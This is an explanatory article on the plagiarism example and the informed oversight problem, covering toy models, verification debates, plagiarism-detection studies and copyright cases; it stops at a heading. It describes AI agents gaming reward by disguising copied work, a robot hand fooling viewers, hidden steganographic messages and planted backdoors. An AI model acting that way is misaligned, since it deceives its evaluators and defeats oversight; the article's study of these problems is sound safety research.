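# Plagiarism and hidden sources: why an AI's output cannot always be checked by looking at it

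## What is the plagiarism example?

The plagiarism example is a thought experiment about how people train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A developer wants an AI system to write original work, and trains it by having a person score each piece it produces. The system copies an existing work and changes enough of the wording to disguise the copy. The person would recognise the copy at once if they had the original beside it, but they do not know which of many thousands of works to compare it with. They think the piece is excellent and give it a high score, and the training then makes the system more likely to copy again.

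Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published the example in a blog post in March 2016. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published their own version later that year. Both illustrate what Christiano named the informed oversight problem, which is how to make sure that whoever scores an AI system's work knows enough about it to score it correctly. In the example, training goes wrong even though the person is cleverer than the system, whereas much of the worry about supervising AI concerns systems that are cleverer than their supervisors.

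### Training on a score

The example assumes reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a program by trial and error instead of writing out instructions for it. The program, called the *agent*, receives a task x, such as a request for an essay on *Hamlet*, and returns an *output* y, which is the finished essay without any record of how the agent made it. An *evaluator*, either a person or another program, looks at the task and the output and gives a score B(x, y), which is the agent's *reward*. The agent makes many attempts, and after each round the training procedure adjusts the agent's internal settings so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Saunders's proposed solution to Christiano's problem, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, describes the procedure as a search for a policy A (a rule that turns each task into an output) that earns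 a high reward.

U(x, y) is the output's true worth to the user, taking every relevant fact into account. Nobody can determine U from the output during training, so the procedure uses only B, and the developer hopes that B tracks U closely enough. Saunders gives the goal as a policy that maximises U(x, A(x)) "to the best of A's ability". The qualification matters because a weak agent will write weak essays whatever its reward, so the goal is only for the agent to use the ability it has to make U high.

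B does not have to be perfect for this to work. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment, gives a sufficient condition: B should be an "efficient estimate" of U relative to the agent. Roughly, the agent should have no way to foresee in which direction B will err. One can write this as

E_A[B(x, y)] = E_A[U(x, y)] for every output y within the agent's reach,

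where E_A is the expected value given everything that the agent has worked out while producing y. An evaluator who is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too generous, in ways that the agent cannot predict, meets the condition, and an agent that pursues B will then pursue U as well. The trouble starts when the agent can predict a mistake in its own favour.

Such mistakes also occur outside writing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) discusses an agent that cleans an office. U might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training attempt, so B checks something quicker, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the agent isn't penalized for dirt under the rug. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a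 survey, describes a real experiment of this kind, in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images while it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of towards it, because the viewers could not tell the difference on a flat image.

### The essay and the library

Christiano's agent has trained on a large database of critical analyses, and the developer now wants it to write a new one. U has two parts here because the user wants the analysis to be both good and original. A competent reader can easily judge quality by checking whether the argument holds up, but originality is hard to judge because it depends on the output's *provenance*, meaning the true history of how the agent made it, including every *source* (any text, solution, hint or idea) that the agent drew on.

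In Saunders's retelling, the database becomes a library. The agent is supposed to use the books as material for its analysis without plagiarising them, so the developer cannot simply block its access to the library. The library is so large that the evaluator can look at only a small fraction of it while working out a reward.

Christiano also describes several degrees of borrowing. In the crudest, the agent takes an existing analysis and replaces words with synonyms. It can go further and restructure the analysis, so that the points come in a different order and no paragraph matches one in the source. Or it can borrow only the ideas and none of the sentences. Each step makes the copying harder to recognise, even for an evaluator who has the source, and makes it less obvious that anything is wrong. Critics often take ideas from one another, and whether an uncredited idea spoils the work depends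 on what the user asked for. Borrowing only ideas is acceptable if the user wanted fresh wording, but it is as bad as swapping synonyms if the user wanted a new interpretation.

Some invented numbers show how training could lead an agent to copy. Suppose the evaluator scores analyses from 0 to 10 for quality and gives 0 to any that she recognises as copied. The best analysis the agent can write unaided deserves a 6, and the database holds one that deserves a 9. If the evaluator recognises the disguised copy with probability p, copying scores 9(1 − p) on average, while honest work scores 6. Copying therefore scores higher whenever p is below one third, even though the copy is worth nothing to a user who asked for new work. For a more capable agent whose own best analysis deserves an 8, copying scores higher only when p is below one ninth. On these assumptions, the weaker agent has more to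 gain from copying, so it makes sense that the plagiarist in the example is a weak agent.

The agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone. Training makes whatever scores well more frequent, however the agent arrived at it. Clumsy copies that the evaluator recognises get no reward and disappear, so the copies that remain are the ones disguised well enough for her to miss.

### The rewritten novel

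*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, credits the underlying point to Christiano and uses a novel instead of an essay as its example. The agent learns from a corpus of human novels and has to write original ones. It is quite a bit less intelligent than a human by many measures, but it still plagiarises a novel and applies a simple rewriting scheme to the text before submitting it.

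A mechanical change to the wording is enough to defeat a text search, which looks for matching strings of words. The copying is still plain to a person who reads the two books side by side and compares what happens in them and to whom. The evaluator in this version has the skill to make that judgement, but she lacks a *pointer*, meaning information that tells her which source to compare the output with.

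Christiano's degrees of borrowing blur this division somewhat, because a careful reader who has both texts may still be unable to judge whether one plagiarizes the other when they share only an idea. The novel version avoids such cases by keeping the disguise shallow, so it better illustrates the problem of a missing pointer to the source. The essay version is closer to the range of things a human or AI writer might do with a library.

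### Why the evaluator is the abler party

Both versions deliberately make the evaluator more capable than the agent, because a less capable evaluator could fail for unsurprising reasons. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk for a general audience in the same year, Taylor describes an AI system that composes stories for a human to reward. She notes that a system much smarter than the human might manipulate or coerce the human into giving a bad story a high score. A less intelligent system could not do that, but it could still plagiarize, which can be easier to do than to detect. Making the agent weaker rules out manipulation and superior cunning, leaving only the difference in what the agent and the evaluator know.

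Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as an AI system's abilities pull further ahead of its overseer's. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI systems safe, and it proposes using AI systems to help with oversight. If the gap in ability were the only difficulty, a sufficiently strong evaluator would solve the problem. The plagiarism example shows that an evaluator with better judgement can still fail if it doesn't know which sources the agent used.

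The hope was important in 2016. Christiano had proposed approval-directed agents, which would choose whatever action a human overseer would rate most highly after time to think it over. The appeal was that nobody would have to write human values down as a formula. Taylor and Yudkowsky's agenda describes "do what a trusted human would have approved of" as a target that might be relatively easy to formalise and that an AI system might pursue without many harmful side effects. TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone published in 2009, was a more limited precursor in which a learning program pursues the short-term approval of a human trainer.

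Plans of this type assume, as Taylor and colleagues spell out, that a smarter agent, such as a human, can adequately oversee a simpler one if it has time to deliberate. If that were true, developers could start with people overseeing weak systems and then raise the ability of both sides together, keeping the overseer slightly more capable at each stage. In the plagiarised novel example, the overseer is smarter than the system, but the reward is wrong from the start. Arbital therefore calls the informed oversight problem a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents and other approaches based on reinforcement learning. Christiano suggested having the agent submit a report with its work, such as a list of sources, which raises the question of why the agent would fill it in honestly.

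Taylor and colleagues also distinguish informed oversight from the problem in the office-cleaning case, where the user could find the dirt given a few hours but cannot spend those hours on every attempt. Informed oversight remains a problem even when feedback is easy to get, because the system may be complex and possibly deceptive. In practice the two problems can overlap. The plagiarism example is partly about limited time, since an evaluator with unlimited time could read the whole library. But that time would have to go into reading other books, because rereading the agent's essay would help little.

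According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), developers now commonly use human feedback to train systems built on large language models (the kind of program behind today's chatbots), and operators often judge deployed agents by signals such as how often users disapprove. The paper is concerned with tired or inattentive people, who may approve a plan because its rationale reads fluently, and whose approval then feeds back into training. Rest or better working conditions might prevent some of these lapses, but the evaluator in the plagiarism example may be fully alert and still have no reason to object to the essay.

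Christiano called the case simple and contrived, which is fair, since one more unoriginal essay does little harm. In a footnote to her talk, Taylor explains that stories stand in for more important outputs, such as an AI system's plans for curing cancers, which people would have to evaluate before acting on them. The evaluator's position might carry over to those plans, even though a borrowed cure would be as welcome as a new one. She has to reward a plan based on what she can see in it, while the agent may have drawn on things she cannot see.

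Christiano later added a note to his March 2016 writing, saying that by the end of that year the problem no longer seemed the most serious of the open problems in his programme. He did not say that it had been solved. He returned to informed oversight in a later post, this time using the example of an agent that defends a computer system against attackers.

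## Why can a more capable evaluator still miss the copying?

The case for having a capable evaluator score a weaker agent rests on a result from probability theory. Suppose the evaluator knows everything that the agent knows by the time it hands in an output y, and perhaps a good deal more. She scores y at her best estimate of its true worth, so B(x, y) = E_B[U(x, y)], where E_B is the expected value given everything that she knows. The agent doesn't know what extra information she has, so it can only predict her score, and its prediction works out as

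E_A[B(x, y)] = E_A[E_B[U(x, y)]] = E_A[U(x, y)].

The last step uses the law of total expectation. If the agent and a better-informed evaluator start from the same beliefs and reason correctly, the agent's best guess at the evaluator's estimate is its own current estimate. For example, if the agent had reason to expect the evaluator to value an essay at 8, it would have the same reason to value the essay at 8 itself.

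Suppose an agent writes an essay on *Hamlet* that depends on a claim about when Shakespeare wrote a certain scene. The agent thinks the claim is as likely to be right as wrong. The essay is worth 8 if the claim is right and 4 if it is wrong, and the evaluator, who knows the date, will score it correctly. The agent therefore expects a score of 6, which is also what it thinks the essay is worth. If it could write a safer essay worth 7, it would expect a 7 and do better to hand that one in. The scores therefore meet Arbital's condition, and from the agent's point of view, maximising them is the same as maximising true worth.

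The argument can fail if the agent knows even one relevant thing that the evaluator does not. Suppose one in ten of the essays that look like a 9 to her are disguised copies, worth 0, and she cannot tell which. Her best estimate for each is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and her scores are right on average over the whole batch. But the agent knows when it has copied an essay, and for that essay E_A[B] is 8.1 and E_A[U] is 0. The agent can therefore predict that she will score it too high, even though she has made no mistake in her reasoning.

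Being more capable than the agent helps the evaluator find problems she can work out from the essay, such as a gap in its argument, but she can't infer from the essay alone that the text came from a particular source. The agent didn't have to infer this, because it had the source open before it started writing. Arbital traces the problem to thoughts that the agent has while choosing its output and the evaluator does not have. Similarly, a professor may know far more about *Hamlet* than her student does without knowing which essay the student was reading the night before.

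### A toy model of copying

Christiano also stated the problem mathematically, replacing the library with a function O that turns any string of 0s and 1s into another string of the same length. Anyone can submit a string and see the result, which counts as one query, but the only way to find the input that gave a result is to try inputs until one fits. The agent is given a short string x and must answer with a string y that is ten times as long. The answer is good if O(y) begins with x, unless y = O(zxx) for some string z, where zxx is z followed by two copies of x. In that case, y is worth nothing.

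These worthless answers also pass the test. For them to pass, O(O(zxx)) must begin with x for every z, so O cannot be completely random. In the essay example, a y that passes the test is a piece that reads well, and zxx is the source behind a copy.

The following arithmetic, which is not Christiano's, illustrates the size of the problem. If x is 8 bits long, then y is 80 bits and z is 64 bits.

| Step | Queries to O |
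|---|---|
| Agent finds a passing y honestly | about 256 |
| Agent makes a passing y by cheating | 1 |
| Evaluator tests whether O(y) begins with x | 1 |
| Evaluator finds the z behind a cheat | up to 2^64 |
| Evaluator checks a z that someone hands her | 1 |

An honest agent tries strings y until the first 8 bits of O(y) match x. Each try succeeds with probability 1/256, so the search takes about 256 queries on average. A cheating agent picks any z, applies O to zxx and submits the result.

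The evaluator can run the test, but honest answers and cheats both pass it. To expose a cheat she needs to find z among 2^64 candidates, or about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a billion queries a second would take about 585 years. Even if she could make 256 million queries, a million times as many as the honest agent, her chance of finding z would be about 1 in 72 billion. Making the task harder for the agent makes it even harder for her to expose a cheat. An honest search takes about 2^|x| queries, while finding z takes up to 2^(8|x|), the eighth power of that number. When x is 16 bits long, those figures are 65,536 and 2^128.

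Training on the score will favour cheats, however rare they are among all possible answers, because they earn the same score as honest answers and are easier for the agent to produce. Of the 2^80 possible answers, about 2^72 pass honestly and at most 2^64 are cheats, so honest answers outnumber cheats by about 256 to 1. If a passing answer were drawn at random, the evaluator could be over 99% confident that it was honest. But the agent doesn't draw at random, and with time for only 50 queries it would find an honest answer about 18% of the time, whereas it can produce a cheat every time. Likewise, most good essays in the world are original, but that is little evidence that an essay is original if it comes from an agent whose training rewarded copying.

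Once she realises this, the evaluator could mark down everything that passes, but then she would also stop rewarding honest search. Arbital describes the same problem for an agent that should produce pictures of cats without steganographic messages, which are hidden in the image data so that nobody looking at the picture would notice them. An evaluator who cannot detect such messages has to give all cat pictures the same score, so she either rewards pictures with hidden messages or fails to reward clean ones.

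The last row of the table makes the model a good match for plagiarism. Given z, the evaluator needs one query to prove that the answer is worthless, just as the original novel would let her recognise the rewritten one. She lacks only this pointer, and the agent has no reason to supply it because it counts against the agent's own work. With some other hard-to-check answers, the agent does have a reason to supply the missing information. In another of Arbital's examples, an agent hands in part of a sudoku solution, and the evaluator cannot easily tell whether the part belongs to any complete solution. As a commenter on the page notes, an agent with a correct part can justify it and would gladly do so for a higher score. Here, that means showing the rest of the grid.

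### Is judging work easier than producing it?

Much of the work on supervising AI assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gave this as one of five reasons for optimism about OpenAI's plans for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If this is true, people can have AI systems produce research and spend their own time evaluating it. The toy model looks like a counterexample, because an honest answer takes 256 queries to produce, but an evaluator may need 2^64 to be sure that it is not a cheat.

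Evaluating work is indeed easier than producing it across a wide range of tasks. Leike's formal example is NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. He also notes that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, and that shoppers can choose between smartphones they could not build. His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

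That figure is good evidence that reviewers can see something real in a paper for about a hundredth of the effort. It is weaker evidence that they can judge originality, because reviewers who all lack the same source will agree with one another and all be wrong about where the paper came from.

Leike lists exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a given squiggle is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted dog. The toy model is a similar case, since O scrambles its input in much the same way. Leike also gives the example of nutritional supplements. Many do not contain the ingredients on the label, and buyers cannot tell by taking them because they would need a laboratory test they don't have. The plagiarised essay is similar, since the evidence of copying is in a source the evaluator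 doesn't have.

Leike adds a caveat about work designed to mislead. Someone can plant a back door in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will miss it in the training code, even if she is an excellent programmer. She lacks one piece of knowledge that the code's writer has, and the evaluator with the essay is in the same position.

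In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei sorts tasks by how hard they are to check relative to doing them. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. He also observes that preparation can make checking easier. For example, a mathematics competition problem takes no effort to mark with an answer key. A pointer to the source would serve as an answer key for plagiarism. But the organisers of a competition can write one key per problem in advance, whereas each copied essay needs its own pointer, which the evaluator cannot prepare before the agent has chosen what to copy.

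John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution is not generally easier than producing one. He argues that people get the opposite intuition from problems in NP, which are roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

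Christiano replied in the comments, defending the premise. He compared Wentworth's task to building a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If a pile is too close to six inches for anyone to measure the difference, the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a customer who can't tell whether a program stops can ask for one that obviously does. This is a good answer when the customer can insist on a clear case, but it doesn't help with the essay. A well-disguised copy already looks clearly original, so the evaluator has no grounds for sending it back.

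Wentworth replied that the trouble comes from adversaries and from claims about all possible cases. For instance, writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. Christiano agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but said that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks after an explanation. He asked for examples of attacks that stay hard to recognise even after they are explained.

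His plagiarism example does not meet that challenge, and was not meant to, because the evaluator recognises the copy as soon as she has the original. In the exchange with Wentworth, Christiano was defending the claim that problems are easy to confirm. The plagiarism example shows that they can be hard to find, and both can be true of the same essay. Another commenter pointed out that confirming each reported bug does not establish that the code has no others. This matters for training because an evaluator who has to score an essay needs some view on whether a source exists, even when nobody has named one.

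The premise therefore covers only part of the evaluator's job. She can judge an essay's quality in far less time than it would take to write, and she can confirm a suspected source by reading it, but neither ability helps her think of the source in the first place. Leike hopes that AI assistants will find what the evaluator would have missed. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he describes a language model that points out a possible bug, which a person then checks. To help with plagiarism in the same way, an assistant would have to find the original somewhere in the library.

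By 2026 Leike was more optimistic about alignment overall, but he still considered the supervision of systems far beyond human ability unsolved. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) explains that current methods depend on people understanding what AI systems write, and Leike expects trouble once they can't. The evaluator in the plagiarism example understands every sentence of the essay and still misses the copying, so evaluation can fail even before AI systems reach that point.

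### Can the evaluator search the same database?

If the agent copied from a database, the evaluator could presumably search it too. The toy model rules this out by design, because O(zxx) looks nothing like zxx and an almost correct guess at z gives no sign of being close. But a disguised essay still resembles its source in some respect, and a program can use that resemblance to search a large library quickly. How well this works depends on what the agent has changed.

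Turnitin and PlagScan, which are widely used to check students' work, look for text that matches a document on file. The thesis *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that such systems often miss machine-paraphrased plagiarism, and that they miss more of it when the machine has replaced more of the words.

Other methods look for less exact resemblances. BM25, a keyword method, ranks documents by the words they share with the suspect text and gives rare words more weight. Search by meaning uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It returns the documents whose lists are closest to that of the suspect text. In principle, this can find a source that shares no distinctive words with the copy.

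Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, compared both kinds of search in a competition. They had four language models write new papers by merging two, three or four scientific papers, and told them to paraphrase and not copy large chunks. Competitors received 200 of these new papers and had to find the sources among 100,000 papers. The winning system combined BM25 with embeddings and ran a separate search for every sentence of the suspect paper. On average, its first ten suggestions included 85% of a paper's sources, and its first hundred included 96%. BM25 alone, applied to whole papers, found 58% of sources in its first ten suggestions, compared with 44.5% for embeddings alone.

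The organisers think keywords did so well because physics and computer science papers are full of specialised terms that survive heavy paraphrasing. This is encouraging for an evaluator of scientific work. A critical essay on *Hamlet* has fewer such terms, and most of them (Ophelia, the ghost, Elsinore) also appear in most other essays on the play.

The test was also easier for the search systems than catching an agent's copying would be. The organisers chose the 200 papers with help from AI models, and preferred those that kept recoverable traces of their sources. They also made a second set of 543 papers without this selection, by giving one model three papers at once and asking for a new one. The best system they ran on this set still found about 80% of sources in its first ten suggestions, but they could not run the winning team's system because the team had not submitted its code. The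 results were more uneven than on the main set, with more papers on which every system did badly. Greiner-Petter and colleagues could not say whether some of these papers still contained enough of their sources to count as plagiarism.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, ran the experiment closest to Christiano's example, because they measured finding and recognising separately. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each of 480 papers on language technology as a research proposal, and told it to paraphrase skilfully enough to avoid detection. They then asked GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to spot the plagiarism under different conditions.

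| Condition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Source supplied with the proposal | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Model searches an academic database | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Model relies on its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The two models did equally well when they had the source beside the proposal. When the models had to find the source themselves through Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, they missed between a third and a half of the copies. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that the bottleneck is retrieving the right paper, not judging whether two papers are similar. GPT-4o's better memory probably doesn't show skill, since it had written the copies. Gupta and Pruthi also tried 36 of the proposals on Turnitin and on OpenScholar, a research tool that searches 45 million papers partly by meaning, and neither identified any of them.

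Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably search better. OpenScholar was also not designed to detect plagiarism. But the gap between its result and the 85% at PAN is too wide for progress alone to explain. The competition gave the searchers full-length papers, which have many more sentences to match than a proposal does, and a library less than 1/400 the size of OpenScholar's that was guaranteed to contain every source. A larger library is more likely to contain the source, but it also holds more documents that look similar but were not copied.

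Borrowed ideas are even harder to detect. In one AI-written proposal that Gupta and Pruthi examined, the method matched that of a published paper step by step, but the proposal called the original's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". That substitution removes the rare words that BM25 depends on. An embedding may still place the two texts near each other, but it will also place them near many honest papers on the same subject. The evaluator then has to read the candidates to tell which of them, if any, shares the idea, and even a close match may be a coincidence.

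Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that when each text is represented by a single fixed-length list of numbers, there are combinations of documents that no query can return together as the top results. This would matter most for an essay that combines ideas from several unrelated sources, because the evaluator would want to find all of them at once. It matters less for a copy of one source, and the proof does not cover systems that use several lists per text.

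Even an imperfect search can be useful. In the earlier invented example, an unnoticed copy scores 9 and the agent's own work scores 6. If the evaluator caught 68.5% of copies, as GPT-4o did with a search engine, copying would score only about 2.8 on average. But the author of those copies had not trained against the search engine. Training would probably push the agent towards disguises that the search handles badly, or towards sources that are not in the database. The evaluator would then need a better search than the one that worked at first.

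## Why can the finished text not settle the question?

Suppose the evaluator could find the existing work most similar to the agent's essay and compare the two. She could still be unsure whether the agent had copied, because "is it plagiarised?" combines three questions.

Anyone who has both the essay and an existing work can judge whether the two are similar, without knowing who wrote either. To tell whether the agent drew on that work, a reader would need to know what the agent read and what it did with it. To tell whether the agent said so, the reader would need to know what it disclosed when it handed the essay in.

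Whether a text resembles another and whether its writer plagiarised are separate questions, and their answers can differ for the same piece of writing. A critic who quotes a page of *Hamlet* and names the play has borrowed openly, and nobody objects. A critic who puts another's interpretation into new words has also borrowed, though the two texts may share hardly a phrase. Two historians who describe the same battle may write similar paragraphs without either having read the other.

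The evaluator can compare the essay with the texts in the library to see how closely it resembles them, and she can see which sources the agent credited. But she can't tell whether the credits are complete until she knows which sources the agent used, and the essay is only indirect evidence of that.

### Proving that there is no source

A reader can usually show that a text was copied by producing a single source, because nobody rewrites a whole novel scene by scene by accident. Showing that a text is original is harder, since the reader would have to rule out every source the agent could have used.

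Arbital illustrates the difference with two puzzles about a one-way function O, which, like the function in Christiano's toy model, is easy to compute but impractical to run backwards. O could be SHA-256, for example, which turns any input into 256 bits.

In one puzzle, the agent's string y is good if it equals O(111x) for some x, where 111x is three 1s followed by x. The evaluator can't tell whether y is good by looking at it, even if she is much cleverer than the agent. But an agent that made y this way knows x and can give it to her, and she can then confirm that y is good by computing O once. The partial sudoku solution is similar, because its author can fill in the rest of the grid.

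In the other puzzle, y is good if it does *not* equal O(111x) for any short x. The agent is supposed to pick a string at random. If "short" means up to 64 bits, there are about 2^65 short inputs and 2^256 possible strings, so a random string has less than one chance in 10^57 of being bad. An honest agent's string is almost certainly good, but the agent has no proof to give the evaluator, and a dishonest agent's string looks just as random. A brute-force check for cheating would require the evaluator to try all 37 billion billion short inputs.

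One could try to solve this puzzle by making the agent choose its string in a provably random way, such as by throwing dice in front of the evaluator. According to Arbital, this probably would not help with very different problems. It works here only because the evaluator wants the string to be random, which is not true of an essay.

An original essay is like the string in the second puzzle, because its author cannot show that it has no source. The evaluator can still gather evidence. Suppose one essay in ten is a copy and her search finds 68.5% of copies, as GPT-4o's did in Gupta and Pruthi's experiment. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the essay is a copy falls from 10% to about 3.4%. That may be good enough to mark one essay, but it isn't proof, and the figure will be too low if the agent has learned to make copies her search tends to miss.

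The Arbital commenter who made the point about sudoku also observes that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides. The agent will volunteer the ones in its favour, such as how fresh its examples are, so the commenter sees the problem as how to elicit the negative ones. For a copied essay, the decisive negative argument is the name of the source, and the agent may be the only one who knows it.

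The comment mentions a scheme by Katja Grace, apparently the one in her blog post *How to buy a truth from a liar*. A buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from an informant who has a lot of evidence but may show only part of it. The buyer can check that each piece is real but cannot tell what the informant has left out. Grace suggests paying the informant every time the buyer changes her mind within a set period. An informant who wants as much money as possible will not leave her with the wrong answer, because showing her the remaining evidence would change her mind once more and earn another payment.

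In the essay example, the evaluator would start out believing that the work was original, and an agent that had copied could earn a bonus by showing her the source. The bonus would have to exceed whatever the agent lost by confessing. The commenter likes the idea but sees a problem when the same agent also chooses the work. If the bonus is part of its reward, the agent will favour work that comes with a lot to reveal. It might copy an essay to have something to confess, or write an original one that looks copied until it produces evidence that the essay is original. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having a second agent argue the other side, which would separate the two roles.

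### Two identical texts

Even with a complete library of possible sources, a word-for-word match would not prove that a text was copied, because someone can produce the same words without copying them. Copyright law allows for this possibility. It forbids copying a protected work but permits *independent creation*, which means producing a matching work without drawing on the existing one.

In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation* (1936), Judge Learned Hand imagined a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and who by some magic composed it again. Hand considered this man an author who could copyright his poem. Other people could not then legally copy his version, though they could still copy Keats's. If somebody later printed the ode, the printed words would not show which of the two poems they had copied, and so would not show whether they had broken the law.

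Justice O'Connor (1991) used a similar example in *Feist Publications Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service, Inc.*, a US Supreme Court decision, in which two poets who know nothing of each other compose identical poems. Legally, neither poem is novel, but both are original. *Novelty* depends on how much a work adds to what already exists, whatever its author knew, while originality in this sense depends on where the author got it. An invention must be new to be patented, as Hand pointed out, but a poem does not have to be new to be copyrighted.

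An AI system's evaluator needs to know whether the user cares about novelty or provenance. If a user only wants an essay unlike any existing one, the evaluator could compare it with a complete library of existing works and give a low score to any close match, however it came about. But a developer who wants to know what an agent can do needs to know where its answer came from. An agent that works out a known proof by itself may be able to prove something new, but looking the proof up gives no evidence of that ability. Users may also care about provenance because they want to avoid taking credit for someone else's work.

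In these cases the true worth of an output depends on its history h as well as on the task and the text, so one can write it as U(x, y, h). The evaluator sees only x and y. Her best possible score is an average over the histories that could have led to y, weighted by how likely each one is:

B(x, y) = Σ_h P(h | x, y) × U(x, y, h).

In the earlier example, where one in ten of the essays that looked like a 9 was a copy, this average was 8.1. She has to give the text that score whether or not it was copied. A larger library can help her estimate how likely copying is, but she cannot reward original work and punish copying if she bases the score only on the task and the text.

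### How courts infer copying

Courts usually can't observe the copying either. They infer it from the similarity of the two works combined with *access*, the later author's opportunity to see or hear the earlier work. Hand's case shows how carefully courts must compare the works.

Two playwrights sued over the film *Letty Lynton*, claiming that it copied their play *Dishonored Lady*. The play used the story of Madeleine Smith, a young Glasgow woman who stood trial in 1857 on charges of poisoning her lover. Metro-Goldwyn had tried to buy the film rights to the play, but the talks failed, and it bought a novel about the same story instead. The film's makers swore that they had used only the novel and the historical case. Some resemblance between the play and the film was to be expected, since both drew on the same trial.

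Hand compared all four versions and looked for details that the play and the film shared but that the trial and the novel could not explain. His summaries of the plots include these:

| Detail | 1857 trial | Novel | Play | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lover's origin | Jersey | Half Swedish, half English | Argentina | South America |
| Poison | Arsenic | Arsenic | Strychnine | Strychnine |
| How she gets it | Tries to buy it | Takes it from a factory | Finds it at home | Finds it at home |
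| The lover's song | None | None | A Gaucho song | A Gaucho song |
| Who supplies the alibi | Her sister | A passing cyclist | A man who claims she spent the night with him | A man who claims she spent the night with him |

Any one of these matches might be a coincidence. Strychnine, for example, is an unsurprising poison for a thriller. But Hand found whole scenes with the same details in much the same order, and he concluded that the film's makers had used the play.

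Hand's method requires the evaluator to know what other sources were available. Hand noted that a denial of copying is more plausible when the accused had other material that would have served just as well. An agent with a large library nearly always has such material. If its essay argues that Hamlet delays out of doubt, a dozen books may contain the same argument, so a match with any one of them is weak evidence that the agent used that book.

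Evidence of access is also less useful against Christiano's agent than it was against the filmmakers. They had seen the play, which was significant because most people had not. The agent has access to every book in the library by design, so access gives the evaluator no reason to suspect one book more than another. She has to rely almost entirely on similarity.

The film's makers had denied using the play. Hand wrote that, with so many sources in front of them, they might honestly have forgotten what they took, since "nobody knows the origin of his inventions". But he held that unconscious plagiarism breaks the law as much as deliberate plagiarism does.

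A more famous example of unconscious copying involves George Harrison. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd.*, Judge Owen (1976) compared Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" with "He's So Fine", an earlier hit by the Chiffons. Both songs repeat a three-note phrase four times and then a five-note phrase, four times in the earlier song and three in Harrison's. Composers had used both phrases before, but Harrison's own expert witness had never come across them in this sequence. In the recording that Owen examined, "My Sweet Lord" also had the same small ornamental note in the same place. Harrison certainly had access to the earlier song, because it was one of the top hits in England for seven weeks in 1963.

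Owen questioned Harrison at length about how he had composed the song. Harrison described trying out chords in a room above a press conference and developing the song with other musicians, but he could not recall how the key notes had arisen. Owen believed Harrison had not copied deliberately. He still ruled against him, concluding that Harrison had chosen the notes because his subconscious knew they had already worked in a song he did not consciously remember.

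If Owen was right, an honest list of sources from Harrison would have left out the one he copied. Disclosure can therefore fail even when the author tells the truth as he knows it. Something similar could happen with an AI system that absorbed a text during training and has no record of it. Training the system to raise a score would still encourage the copying.

But Owen had no direct evidence of a hidden memory. He inferred it from the similarity and from Harrison's access to the song. Harrison could not explain where the notes came from, but the same would have been true if the similarity were a coincidence. A commentary published by GW Law also disputes some of the similarity, pointing out that the harmonies are not identical, though Owen thought they were. It also questions whether he asked the right questions. Owen relied on an analysis of the written score, but Harrison could not read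 music and had not created the score.

A determined search can also find meaningless similarities. GW Law quotes Hand's opinion in another music case, brought by a plaintiff named Arnstein. Hand showed that one could make two phrases match by moving some notes from the accompaniment to the melody, raising them an octave and cutting the result short. He wrote that this would look like proof to "a mind already set to find piracy" but had no significance.

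An honest essay is especially likely to resemble some book by chance when the library is complete. Suppose an honest essay has one chance in a million of resembling any given book closely enough to look suspicious. In a library of ten million books, the evaluator should expect about ten suspicious matches for every honest essay. She can demand a closer match before accusing anyone, but then she will miss more disguised copies.

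### What the text can show

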